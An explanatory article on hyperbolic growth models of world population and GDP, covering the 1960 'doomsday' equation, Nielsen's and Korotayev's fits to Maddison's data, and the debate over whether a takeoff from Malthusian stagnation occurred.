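# Hyperbolic growth of world population and GDP, and the argument that there was no takeoff from Malthusian stagnation

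## The standard account: long stagnation, then takeoff

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises in proportion to size, so a larger population or economy adds a higher percentage each year. Since 1960 a scattered group of researchers has fitted hyperbolic curves to the long history of world population, and later to that of world output. Most economists hold that living standards hardly moved for thousands of years and that, about two centuries ago, first Britain and then other countries broke out of this stagnation into lasting growth, a change usually called the "takeoff". Whether the fitted curves are consistent with a takeoff is disputed, and the answer depends largely on what stagnated and when the stagnation ended.

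### Growth rates, GDP and Maddison's tables

The annual growth rate of the world's population is the year's births minus its deaths, divided by the population at the start of the year. If the growth rate is constant, the population's doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the percentage rate. World population grew by about 0.27 percent a year between 1500 and 1820, a rate at which it doubles in roughly 260 years. Between 1950 and 1973 it grew by 1.93 percent a year, which gives a doubling time of about 36 years.

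Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2025) defines gross domestic product, or GDP, as the total value added by the production of goods and services in a country or region in a year. Economists measure average income by GDP per person, which is GDP divided by population. Its growth rate is very nearly the growth rate of GDP minus that of population. Between 1500 and 1820, world GDP grew by about 0.32 percent a year and population by 0.27 percent, so income per person grew by only about 0.05 percent a year, a rate at which it would take about 1,400 years to double.

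Most of the output figures in this debate come from the economist Angus Maddison. *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (Maddison, 2003) gives population, GDP and GDP per person for 20 countries, seven regions and the world in AD 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700, 1820 and later years up to 2001. Maddison measured output in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for inflation and for differences in price levels between countries. He mostly started from each country's output in 1990 and worked backwards using estimates of its growth. He warned that the figures before 1820 contain more conjecture than the later ones. *Maddison Database 2010* (Maddison, 2010) carries the series to 2008, and *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024) extends it to 169 countries and to 2022. The accompanying paper, *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024),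 keeps the 1990 price benchmark and adds one from 2011 for recent decades.

| Year | World population (millions) | World GDP (billions of 1990 international dollars) | GDP per person (1990 international dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 231 | 103 | 445 |
| 1000 | 268 | 117 | 436 |
| 1500 | 438 | 248 | 566 |
| 1600 | 556 | 331 | 595 |
| 1700 | 603 | 371 | 615 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 695 | 667 |
| 1870 | 1,272 | 1,113 | 875 |
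| 1913 | 1,791 | 2,732 | 1,525 |
| 1950 | 2,524 | 5,330 | 2,111 |
| 1973 | 3,916 | 16,024 | 4,091 |
| 2001 | 6,149 | 37,194 | 6,049 |

These are the world totals in Maddison's 2003 tables, with GDP per person calculated from the other two columns. Between 1000 and 1820, population nearly quadrupled, while GDP per person rose by about half, an advance that the OECD Development Centre's *The World Economy* calls a "slow crawl". Between 1820 and 2001, GDP per person rose ninefold.

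### The Malthusian mechanism

The usual explanation for the slow growth goes back to Thomas Malthus, the English economist who in 1798 described poverty as the permanent condition of mankind. If farmers in a valley adopt a better plough and the harvest rises by a fifth, everyone at first has a fifth more to eat. Better-fed couples raise more children and fewer people die of hunger or disease, so the population grows. But the valley has no more land than before, and each additional worker adds less to the harvest than the last. Income per person falls until births and deaths balance again. The valley then has at least a fifth more people, who live about as well as their ancestors did before the new plough.

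Malthusian stagnation is the state in which population growth absorbs gains in output, so that income per person stays near a constant level. Economists call that level subsistence, though it can be well above what people need to survive. Population and total output can still grow. A society with better technology than its neighbours should end up more densely populated, but no richer per person.

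Oded Galor (2005), in *Unified Growth Theory*, a survey chapter for the *Handbook of Economic Growth*, finds this pattern in several places. China's population rose from 103 million in 1500 to 381 million in 1820, yet income per person was about $600 a year at both dates. The potato reached Ireland in the middle of the seventeenth century and fed two centuries of population growth without much improvement in living standards. In England the mechanism ran in reverse after the Black Death of 1348–49 cut the population from about 6 million to about 3.5 million. The survivors had more land each, and real wages tripled over the next 150 years. Population then recovered, and by the 1560s wages had fallen back to near their level before the plague. Because wages could rise for 150 years, "stagnation" fits only as a description of the trend over many centuries.

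Galor (2024) restates the theory, again under the main title *Unified Growth Theory*, and cites further tests that he reads as support. They include a comparison of countries between the years 1 and 1500 and a study of 17 countries from 900 to 1870.

The standard account rests in good part on Maddison's tables, but Maddison himself rejected it for Western Europe. His tables show income per person there rising from $400 in 1000 to $1,204 in 1820. He saw "a sustained process of slow per capita growth" that began in the eleventh century and sped up substantially in the nineteenth, and he contrasted this with the view that Europe went through centuries of "Malthusian torpor" and then a sudden takeoff.

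### Unified growth theory

Malthus's mechanism explains stagnation but not how it ended, and twentieth-century growth models mostly described modern economies and ignored earlier millennia. Galor, an economist at Brown University, wanted a single theory of both stagnation and modern growth. He and David Weil published the first version in 2000, and he later named the approach unified growth theory. In it, economies pass through three regimes.

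In the Malthusian regime, technology improves slowly and population growth takes up nearly all the gains. In the post-Malthusian regime, technology improves faster as industry spreads. Higher income still leads to more births, but output grows faster than population, so income per person rises too. Western Europe's income per person grew by 0.15 percent a year between 1500 and 1820 and by 0.95 percent a year between 1820 and 1870, while its annual population growth rose from 0.26 to about 0.7 percent. The third regime, sustained growth, begins when birth rates fall and population growth takes up less of the gains. Galor calculates that population growth in Western Europe equaled about two thirds of the growth in total output between 1500 and 1820, 40 percent between 1820 and 1870, and about 20 percent between 1929 and 1990.

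Galor dates the regimes differently in different publications. In the 2005 chapter, developed regions take off at the beginning of the nineteenth century and less developed ones towards the beginning of the twentieth, with some countries later still. In works from 2008 and 2012, the Malthusian regime ends around 1750 in developed regions and around 1900 in less developed ones, and sustained growth begins in developed regions around 1850. Ron Nielsen, a researcher at Griffith University in Australia and a persistent critic of the theory, uses these later works in *Unified Growth Theory Contradicted by the Absence of Takeoffs* (2016), where he looks for breaks in the data at 1750 and 1900. The date he tests for developed regions is therefore half a century earlier than the one in the 2005 chapter.

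Galor also describes the break as both sudden and gradual. He writes of "the sudden take-off from stagnation to growth" and a "sudden spurt" in the growth rates of income per person and population. In the same chapter he calls the transition gradual, "rapid as it may appear", and denies that any single shock produced a leap in income. By takeoff he means the change from income growth near zero to growth that is noticeable within a few decades. That change is sudden on the scale of human history, but someone who lived through it might not have noticed a jump.

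Galor's explanation starts with a loop between population and technology. A larger population has more potential inventors, a larger market for their inventions and more specialised work, and better techniques then feed more people. He estimates that technological advance raised world population about 400-fold between the Neolithic Revolution (the adoption of farming some 12,000 years ago) and the start of the industrial era. Throughout this period, additional births offset the gains in income. Population growth was thus accelerating during the epoch that the theory describes as stagnant.

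Eventually technology changed so fast that workers needed schooling to keep up, which raised the return on education. Higher incomes let parents afford more children, but the rising return on education gave them a reason to have fewer and spend more on each. At first the effect of income was stronger, so families grew even as schooling spread. As industrialisation went on, the effect of education became stronger and fertility fell. This was part of the demographic transition, the fall in death rates and then in birth rates that slows population growth. Extra output could now go into higher incomes.

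Galor adds a second loop, between technology and the composition of the population. He argues that parents who were inclined to invest in each child earned more and left more descendants, so the inclination spread and in turn sped up technological progress. His evidence includes the genealogies of nearly half a million descendants of European settlers in Quebec between 1608 and 1800, in which founders with moderate fertility had the most descendants in the long run.

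The theory still had to explain how an economy could leave Malthusian stagnation, because Malthusian income is a stable equilibrium, a level to which the economy returns after a disturbance. A large enough shock could push the economy out, but Galor found no such shock in the history of the Industrial Revolution, when productivity rose gradually. He instead built a model in which the equilibrium itself disappears. The pace of technological progress rises slowly, and once it passes a threshold, income no longer returns to any level near subsistence. He compares this to a kettle, in which the water warms for a long time with no visible change and then boils. The causes in the theory are gradual, but they produce a change of regime, which a critic can look for in the data.

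### The account today

Long stagnation followed by a late takeoff is still the standard view among economists. In October 2025 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the economics prize in memory of Alfred Nobel to Joel Mokyr, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for their work on growth through innovation. The Nobel Prize's background text for general readers, *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), presents stagnation as the norm for most of human history. One chart shows income per person in Sweden and Britain from 1300 to 1700, with heavy ploughs, windmills and the printing press marked. Incomes rise and fall, with almost no lasting increase. A second chart covers the past 200 years, when income in the two countries grew by about 1.5 percent a year.

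The Nobel Prize text explains the change from stagnation to sustained growth without Malthus. Following the economic historian Mokyr, it distinguishes knowing why something works from knowing how to do it. Before the Industrial Revolution, craftsmen knew a lot about how to do things but little about why they worked, so one invention seldom led to the next. The Scientific Revolution brought the two kinds of knowledge together, and Britain had the skilled artisans and the openness to change that turned ideas into products. Galor's theory holds that early inventions kept coming but population growth absorbed the gains, while Mokyr's holds that the stream of inventions dried up. The two accounts agree on the shape of the curve but differ over its cause, so evidence against the Malthusian mechanism would not by itself disprove the stagnation.

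Bruno Caprettini (2025) writes in *Nobel Prize in Economics*, a University of St. Gallen explanation of the award, that until 1800 all human societies stagnated, apart from short bursts of growth that war, epidemics and natural disasters wiped out within a few generations. According to *The Maddison Project* (2024), from the Groningen Growth and Development Centre, which maintains Maddison's tables, pockets of growth existed before 1820, but the world economy began to accelerate only after that year. The 1820 date fits income per person better than total output. In Maddison's 2003 tables, the growth rate of world GDP had already doubled before 1820, from 0.15 percent a year between 1000 and 1500 to 0.32 percent between 1500 and 1820. World population grew faster in each successive period for which he gives a rate, from the first millennium to 1973.

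Nielsen (2016), in *Puzzling properties of the historical growth rate of income per capita explained*, argues that income per capita followed one smooth curve, rising slowly for a very long time and then fast. If he is right, there was no stagnation to escape, and the apparent takeoff is only the steeper part of the same curve.

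## What hyperbolic growth is

The equation for hyperbolic growth has one more factor than the equation for exponential growth. That factor makes the curve become infinite at a particular date and gives it a shape that is easy to mistake for long stagnation followed by a sudden takeoff.

### From exponential to hyperbolic

Let S be the size of a population or an economy and t the year. The expression dS/dt is the amount by which S is increasing per year at a given moment. In exponential growth, the increase is proportional to size:

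dS/dt = kS

Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, which is the constant k at every size. If k is 0.01, a million people add 10,000 in a year and a billion people add 10 million, which is 1 percent in both cases. In hyperbolic growth, the increase is proportional to the square of size:

dS/dt = kS²

The growth rate is now kS, so a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. In *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (Nielsen, 2015), Nielsen solves this equation by switching to the reciprocal, Z = 1/S. The square then cancels out and leaves dZ/dt = −k. The reciprocal falls by the same amount every year, so it equals a − kt, where a is its value in year 0. Turning it back into a size gives

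S = 1/(a − kt)

The denominator shrinks to zero in the year a/k, the singularity date, when the curve reaches infinity. An exponential curve also rises without limit, but it has a finite value at every date.

Substituting the solution into kS gives a growth rate of 1/(singularity date − t), so the rate depends only on the number of years left before the singularity. It is 1 percent a year with 100 years left and 10 percent with 10 years left. The next doubling always takes half the time left. The rule of 70 overstates the doubling time because it assumes a constant growth rate, whereas this one keeps rising. With 100 years left, the rule gives 70 years, but the curve doubles in 50.

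### A worked example

The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner (1975), in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, argued that emigration to other planets could not relieve overcrowding on Earth. He put k for world population at 5 × 10⁻¹² per person per year, which means that each additional billion people raises the growth rate by half a percentage point. From the 3.73 billion people alive in 1972 he calculated that 54 years remained, which gave a singularity date of 2026. Later authors usually quote his curve with the date 2025:

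population = 200 billion / (2025 − year)

The 200 billion is 1/k. Both numbers look heavily rounded, but Kononov (2015), in *Мистика и истина гиперболического закона* ("Mysticism and truth of the hyperbolic law"), reports that a least-squares fit to population estimates for 1650 to 1970 gives almost exactly these values.

| Year | Years left | Population (billions) | Growth rate (percent a year) | People added per year (millions) | Years to next doubling |
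|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 200 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 100 |
| 1925 | 100 | 2 | 1 | 20 | 50 |
| 1975 | 50 | 4 | 2 | 80 | 25 |
| 2000 | 25 | 8 | 4 | 320 | 12.5 |

Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. ThatsMaths' *A Simple Growth Function* (2013) attributes this pattern to world population during the second millennium. The halving is why the curve can reach infinity on a particular date. The doubling times after 1825 are 100, 50, 25, 12.5 years and so on, and their total never exceeds 200 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before 2025.

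Von Hoerner took the singularity, the date at which the curve reaches an infinite population, as a sign that the law would fail shortly before then, and predicted "some drastic change within the next few decades". For 2001 the curve gives 8.3 billion people, while the actual population in Maddison's tables was 6.1 billion.

### The reciprocal plot

If size S follows a simple hyperbola, 1/S equals a − kt, so a graph of 1/S against time is a falling straight line. For von Hoerner's curve, with population in billions, 1/S is 1 in 1825, 0.5 in 1925, 0.25 in 1975 and 0.125 in 2000. It falls by 0.005 every year and reaches zero in 2025. Von Hoerner drew this kind of graph for the years from 1700 to 1970, and Nielsen later made it his main tool.

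To fit a hyperbola, one draws the straight line that best matches the reciprocals of the data. The line's slope gives k, and it meets the time axis at the singularity date. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (Nielsen, 2015) fits world GDP between 1000 and 1955, measured in billions of 1990 international dollars, with a = 0.01684 and k = 0.000008539. Dividing a by k gives a singularity date of 1972. For 1820, the formula gives a GDP of about 770 billion dollars, compared with 695 billion in Maddison's tables.

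Directions are reversed on this plot, so the line bends upward when growth becomes slower than hyperbolic and downward when it becomes faster. Exponential growth appears as a falling curve that flattens out and never touches the axis.

The plot also changes how large an error looks. Suppose an estimate is 50 million people too low. If the true population is 300 million, the reciprocal of the population in billions comes out as 4 instead of 3.33, a gap of 0.67. If the true population is 4.05 billion, the same error produces a gap of only 0.003. Nielsen warns that the plot magnifies discrepancies at small sizes. For the same reason, it shrinks them at large sizes, which matters when someone uses it to look for a takeoff.

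### The scale exponent

Growth can speed up with size without doing so in strict proportion. David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses a more general equation in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020):

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is size, s is a constant, and the growth rate is s·y^B. The scale exponent B is the power of size to which the growth rate is proportional. An exercise from the MAA, the Mathematical Association of America, leads students through the solution. They collect the terms in y on one side, giving y^−(1+B) dy = s dt, and integrate both sides. In Roodman's notation, with T for the singularity date, the result for any B above zero is

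y = [sB(T − t)]^(−1/B)

The growth rate along this curve is 1/[B(T − t)]. Any positive B produces a singularity, but for a given current growth rate, the singularity comes later if B is smaller. A quantity that grows by 2 percent a year today will reach the singularity in 50 years if B is 1 and in 100 years if B is 1/2.

| B | Name | Solution | When size doubles, the growth rate | Each doubling takes |
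|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exponential | y₀·e^(st), where y₀ is the size at t = 0 | stays the same | as long as the last |
| 1/2 | Quadratic hyperbolic | 4/[s²(T − t)²] | rises by 41 percent | 71 percent as long as the last |
| 1 | Simple hyperbolic | 1/[s(T − t)] | doubles | half as long as the last |

A quadratic hyperbola quadruples whenever the time left halves. On the reciprocal plot, it appears as part of a parabola. Nielsen notes in *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research* (2017) that, among growth curves, only the simple hyperbola gives a straight line there. Plotting 1 divided by the square root of size would straighten a quadratic one. The choice between the two forms matters for world GDP, because Nielsen fits it with B = 1, while Roodman's preferred estimate, from a series that begins in 10,000 BC, is 0.55.

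Roodman straightens his curves differently, by putting both size and the number of years left before the singularity on logarithmic scales, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. Every hyperbola becomes a straight line whose steepness is 1/B. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) plots the same world GDP series in three ways. On ordinary axes it looks like a hockey stick. With a logarithmic scale for GDP alone, it still curves upward, so growth was faster than exponential. When time is also on a logarithmic scale, counting back from 2047, the points lie close to a line. This last graph works for any B, but it requires choosing a singularity date first.

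### Curves that look similar

Several other curves can look like a hyperbola over a limited range. One is the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst devised for populations with limited resources. It follows dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where K is the largest population the environment can support. Growth is almost exponential at first, at a rate close to r, but the rate falls as the population grows, reaching half of r when N is half of K and zero when N equals K. In a hyperbola the growth rate rises with size, so even rough figures for growth at different sizes can distinguish the two.

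A double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially, is much harder to tell apart from a hyperbola. For example, a population could start at 1 billion in 1825 and grow by 0.5 percent a year, as on von Hoerner's curve, with the growth rate doubling every hundred years. By 1925 it would have 2.1 billion people, compared with 2 billion on von Hoerner's curve. In 1975 the figures would be 3.7 and 4 billion, a gap that errors in historical estimates could easily hide. By 2000 they would be 5.5 and 8 billion. In 2025, when the hyperbola becomes infinite, the double exponential is at 8.7 billion and growing by 2 percent a year. It grows enormously fast in later centuries but never reaches a singularity. Roodman points out that a well-known model of population and technology, published by the demographer Ronald Lee in 1988, produces double exponentials. A close fit to a hyperbola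 is therefore weak evidence for a singularity unless the data run close to the singularity's supposed date.

Growth can also accelerate when every part of an economy grows exponentially. Suppose farming makes up 99 percent of output and grows by 0.1 percent a year, while manufacturing makes up 1 percent and grows by 2 percent a year. Total output at first grows by about 0.12 percent a year. Manufacturing catches up with farming after some 240 years, when total growth is a little over 1 percent, and total growth then keeps rising towards 2 percent without reaching it. The economist Robin Hanson has described the whole of human history with a sum of this kind. Unlike a hyperbola, such a sum has distinct periods, and the change from one to the next can be dated from the growth rates.

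### Why a hyperbola seems to bend

Nielsen attributes the apparent takeoff to the shape of a hyperbola, which seems to have a slow part and a fast part joined by a transition. For example, on a chart that runs from AD 1 to 2000 and up to 8 billion people, von Hoerner's curve is at about 1 percent of the chart's height in AD 25, 6 percent in 1625 and 12.5 percent in 1825. It then climbs the remaining seven eighths in 175 years.

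The drawn curve turns most sharply where it climbs at 45 degrees, so the date of the turn depends on the chart's proportions and end date, even though the equation stays the same. On a square chart, the turn comes in about 1801, which readers may attribute to the Industrial Revolution. If the same chart is twice as tall as it is wide, the turn moves to 1709, and if it is twice as wide as it is tall, to 1867. Ending the chart earlier moves the turn much further. On a square chart with the final year's population at the top, the curve seems to take off around 1540 if the chart ends in 1900, and around 1140 if it ends in 1500.

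Computer engineers have had a similar argument. The average response time of a single server, relative to the time needed to handle one request, is 1/(1 − load), a hyperbola with its singularity at full load. Some engineers placed a "knee" in this curve at 70 percent load. Gunther (2009), in *Mind Your Knees and Queues*, replied that a true knee requires an abrupt change of slope, and this curve has none. Response time is twice the minimum at 50 percent load and four times the minimum at 75 percent. When he drew the curve with the same scale on both axes, the sharpest turn was at zero load, where it can't warn of overload. A programmer's blog post, *Knee surgery* (2011), plots another hyperbola at several scales and finds the knee in a different place each time, and the knee disappears when both axes are logarithmic.

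Exponential curves can be misread in the same way. Von Hoerner reproduced two graphs of the same quantity growing by 3.3 percent a year. The curve looks almost level when time is marked in years, but rises off the top of the graph when time is marked in generations. Plotting size on a logarithmic scale removes this illusion by making an exponential curve straight. A hyperbola still curves upward on that scale because its growth rate is rising.

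Changing a chart's axes does not change the growth rate, which on von Hoerner's curve passes 0.1 percent a year in 1025, 0.5 percent in 1825 and 1 percent in 1925. A hyperbola has no corner, so it has no takeoff in that sense. But if a takeoff means the time when growth first becomes fast enough to notice within a lifetime, even a perfect hyperbola has one, and its date depends on how much growth counts as noticeable.

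## The curves fitted to population and GDP

### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the department of electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Most later work on hyperbolic population growth starts from this paper.

They began with a population whose members each have a fertility and a mortality, so that the growth rate is the difference between the two. Biologists usually let this rate fall as numbers rise, because crowded animals compete for food, and the result is the logistic curve. The Illinois authors argued that people differ from fruit flies in a milk bottle because they can communicate. People can form coalitions, until humanity as a whole resembles a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition may play better. The authors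 therefore let the growth rate rise with some power of population and left it to the data to determine the power. The solution has the form

population = C / (T − year)ⁿ

where T is the singularity date, C is a constant and n is 1 divided by the scale exponent B.

A search of the literature gave them 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They threw out figures that seemed to be copies of one another, and they used world totals because migration and local disasters partly cancel out at that scale. They then fitted all three constants by least squares, the method that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

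- T = 2026.87 ± 5.50
- C = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- n = 0.990 ± 0.009

The root mean square deviation, a kind of average error, was about 7 percent. The most interesting result is that n came out close to 1, although nothing in the method forced it to. This n corresponds to a B of 1.01, so the curve fitted to the estimates is almost exactly a simple hyperbola.

The Friday in the title is the date 2026.87 converted into a day of the year. The estimate has a margin of five and a half years on either side, so naming a day was obviously a joke, and Kononov (2015) points out that the day is also von Foerster's 115th birthday. The paper's other jokes include a lone "Adam", whom the formula places about 200 billion years ago, long before any astronomer's date for the universe, and emigration into space as a remedy for crowding, provided that the travellers get no permit to come back. TIME's *Doomsday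 in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention.

The serious proposal was a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold world population steady at some unspecified level. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family, for instance by taxing larger families heavily. The authors rejected the usual warning about famine. Because population had stayed close to their curve through several technological revolutions, they concluded that people had always found the technology to feed themselves and would do so for at least three more generations. They predicted that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. Nielsen later used a smooth curve through the Industrial Revolution as evidence for a different conclusion,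 that there was no takeoff from Malthusian stagnation.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also claims that, with the formula and the population evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But nobody in Charlemagne's time had estimates of world population, so the claim relies on figures that scholars reconstructed a thousand years later.

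The curve fits worst at its early end. For AD 1 the formula gives about 95 million people, while Maddison's 2003 tables have 231 million. Nielsen puts the spread of estimates for that year at about 30 percent on either side of the average, but even a figure 30 percent below Maddison's would be 162 million. The 1960 paper must have used much lower numbers. Its average error of 7 percent over 24 points limits the largest single error to about 34 percent, so any estimate it used for the time of Christ can hardly have exceeded 150 million. The close fit over "two millennia" therefore depended partly on early figures that later scholars raised.

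### Replies and later checks

Walt Kelly referred to the paper in three cartoons, and *Science* gave 11 pages of its 24 March 1961 issue to *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961), a set of letters from six readers with a reply from the paper's three authors. In June the demographer Ansley Coale took up the subject, and the three replied again. A further reply, on the difference between "projections" and "forecasts", followed in April 1962. The dispute was partly about method. Demographers project a population from its fertility and mortality, while the natural scientists also wanted to account for people's ability to communicate and so increase their own resources.

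Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists this exchange and two later checks in the same journal, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Maddison's tables also show population ahead of schedule in the 1970s. They give 3.92 billion people for 1973, 13 percent more than the formula's 3.46 billion. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms, 2010) found population still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday. But the model no longer fitted once data up to 2010 were added, and Willms proposed versions of the logistic curve instead.

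Population being above the curve was weaker support for the formula than it seemed, because a population that starts above the curve can stay there for two decades after its growth rate drops below the required one. Comparing totals therefore reveals the drop late. The formula requires the growth rate to keep rising, from 1.8 percent a year in 1973 to 3.8 percent in 2001. World population grew by an average of 1.6 percent a year between those dates, and by 2001 the formula's figure was a billion people too high.

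The singularity date also depends on the exponent. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the formula, suggests moving the singularity to about 2100 and raising the exponent n to 1.17, which also gives a reasonably good fit by eye. A curve with these values that passes through Maddison's figure for 1950 gives 245 million people in AD 1000 and about 500 million in 1500, compared with 268 and 438 million in his tables. Estimates that end in 1958 can therefore fit a singularity some 70 years after 2026, as long as the exponent changes too.

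### One hyperbola or several

Richard Fowler, a physicist at the University of Oklahoma, reached the same law by fitting population estimates back to 8000 BC. He called it "binary" growth because the yearly increase depends on the square of the population. In *Binary Population Growth Processes* (Fowler, 1983), he needed two hyperbolas to fit the estimates. On the first, from 8000 BC to 1600, each additional billion people raises the growth rate by 0.21 percentage points a year. On the second, from 1600 to 1978, each additional billion raises it by 0.51 points. The estimates differ from the first curve by 12 percent on average and from the second by 4.3 percent. Fowler thought the speed-up might have begun around AD 1000 and that the plagues of the late Middle Ages had hidden it for centuries.

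Nielsen divides the past differently. He uses compilations by Scott Manning and the US Census Bureau of population estimates that go back to 10,000 BC. On the reciprocal plot, where a simple hyperbola is a falling straight line, he finds three lines. The table gives his constants for the equation S = 1/(a − kt), where S is the population in billions, and the populations and growth rates calculated from them.

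| Years fitted | a | k | Singularity date | Population on the curve, start to end (millions) | Growth rate, start to end (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–500 BC | 2.282 | 0.02210 | AD 103 | 4.5 to 75 | 0.01 to 0.17 |
| AD 500–1200 | 6.940 | 0.003448 | 2013 | 192 to 357 | 0.07 to 0.12 |
| AD 1400–1950 | 9.123 | 0.004478 | 2037 | 350 to 2,560 | 0.16 to 1.14 |

Nielsen gives a growth rate of 0.25 percent for 500 BC, which does not agree with his constants. At either that rate or the one his constants imply, population was growing faster in 500 BC than a thousand years later. The first curve goes to infinity in AD 103, but population stopped following it about six centuries earlier.

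Nielsen calls each shift from one curve to another a "demographic transition", though the phrase normally means the modern fall in death rates and then in birth rates. His first transition lasted from 500 BC to AD 500. In *Unified Growth Theory Contradicted by the Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Growth*, Nielsen (2016) reports that population peaked around AD 1 and then fell to a low point between 400 and 500. His description of the transition as a passage from growth to growth leaves out this decline, which lasted four centuries or more.

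His second transition, from 1200 to 1400, coincides with five disasters: the Mongol conquests, the European famine of 1315–18, a long famine in China, the Black Death and the fall of the Yuan dynasty. By the death tolls he cites, they killed nearly 90 million people. Nielsen calls the effect on the curve a small distortion, but the next curve starts at 350 million in 1400, about a quarter below the 473 million that the curve for 500–1200 would have reached by then. The new curve is 30 percent faster than the old one, measured by k.

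Fowler and Nielsen agree that one hyperbola is not enough, but they disagree about the direction of the earliest change. In Fowler's curve, the growth rate rises slowly with population before 1600 and faster afterwards. In Nielsen's, it rises fastest before 500 BC, when an additional billion people would have raised it by 2.2 percentage points, ten times Fowler's figure. Fowler's curve implies about 45 million people in 8000 BC if it passes through Maddison's total for 1600, while Nielsen's implies fewer than 6 million.

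Fowler knew that the figures for 8000 BC to AD 1 in Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's widely used atlas of population history departed systematically from his curve. To fit them, he had to add a constant growth rate of 0.06 percent a year, and if that rate had applied throughout the past, there would have been no people before 30,000 BC. McEvedy and Jones avoided this problem by assuming that population stagnated before 7000 BC. Fowler found such a long standstill harder to imagine than slow growth with occasional ups and downs, but this argument from plausibility doesn't settle which estimates are right.

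Russian researchers also found that the constants changed. Sergey Tsirel concluded that population grew faster between the fifth and first millennia BC than the later hyperbola implies, which agrees with Nielsen's first line. The slowdown in the first millennium AD is hard to see on an ordinary graph because the increase in recent centuries is so much larger. In Kononov's view, the classic fits depend almost entirely on estimates for 1650 to 1970. He finds that other periods followed their own laws, with stagnation between them. He and Nielsen have similar data for the centuries around AD 1 but describe them in opposite terms.

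Nielsen also fitted a single hyperbola to Maddison's population figures for 1000 to 1950, with a = 7.739 and k = 0.003765. Its singularity date is 2056. The table compares this curve with the 1960 formula. Values for both curves are rounded to three figures.

| Year | Maddison's tables (millions) | 1960 formula | Nielsen's hyperbola for 1000–1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 231 | 95 | 129 |
| 1000 | 268 | 187 | 252 |
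| 1500 | 438 | 362 | 478 |
| 1700 | 603 | 580 | 747 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 913 | 1,130 |
| 1913 | 1,791 | 1,650 | 1,860 |
| 1950 | 2,524 | 2,430 | 2,520 |
| 1973 | 3,916 | 3,460 | 3,220 |
| 2001 | 6,149 | 7,150 | 4,870 |

Nielsen's curve fits much better than the other in AD 1000 but worse in 1700, when it is 24 percent too high. Neither curve is close to the figure for AD 1. In the 2010 edition of Maddison's tables, which Nielsen uses, that figure is 75 percent above his curve. He attributes the gap to a peak in population around that time.

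The fitted singularity dates include 2013, 2027, 2037 and 2056, depending on the estimates and the years each author chose. The broad shape is better established, since every author who fitted the centuries from about 1400 to 1950 found that the growth rate rose roughly in step with population.

### Two formulas for world GDP

Maddison's output figures reached back to AD 1 only from 2001, so the hyperbolas for world GDP are much younger than those for population. Andrey Korotayev, a Russian social scientist, and his colleagues Artemy Malkov and Daria Khaltourina found that a quadratic hyperbola fits the figures for AD 1 to 1973:

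GDP = 17,355,487 / (2005.56 − year)²

GDP is in billions of 1990 international dollars. In *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, Korotayev imitates the 1960 paper by turning the singularity into an "economic doomsday" on Saturday, 23 July 2005. He reports an R² of 0.9986, which would mean the curve accounts for 99.86 percent of the variation in the data. A quadratic form suits his theory, in which output per person above subsistence rises with population.

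Nielsen's simple hyperbola for world output from 1000 to 1955 has its singularity in 1972. He finds that output began to fall behind the curve around 1955. The next table gives the value of each curve in Maddison's benchmark years.

| Year | Maddison's tables (billions of 1990 international dollars) | Korotayev's quadratic hyperbola | Nielsen's simple hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 4 | 59 |
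| 1000 | 117 | 17 | 120 |
| 1500 | 248 | 68 | 248 |
| 1700 | 371 | 186 | 430 |
| 1820 | 695 | 504 | 770 |
| 1870 | 1,113 | 944 | 1,150 |
| 1913 | 2,732 | 2,030 | 1,980 |
| 1950 | 5,330 | 5,620 | 5,290 |
| 1973 | 16,024 | 16,400 | none (singularity in 1972) |

The fitted GDP curve has an R² of 0.9986, but it is too low by a factor of 24 in AD 1 and by a factor of nearly 7 in AD 1000. R² can still be high because it is calculated from errors in dollars rather than as a share of each year's output. The error in AD 1 is 99 billion dollars, which is nearly all of that year's output but less than 1 percent of output in 1973. Among Maddison's ten benchmark years from AD 1 to 1973, 1973 alone accounts for about four fifths of the variation that R² measures, so a curve that fits the twentieth century well will have a high R² however badly it fits the Middle Ages.

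Korotayev's theory does not strictly require the quadratic curve to hold as far back as AD 1. His model divides GDP into a subsistence part, which grows in proportion to population, and a surplus, and only the surplus follows a quadratic hyperbola. In AD 1 nearly all output went on subsistence, so the surplus curve should lie far below total output. But then the formula for total GDP is an approximation for recent centuries, and its stated range of "1–1973" is too wide.

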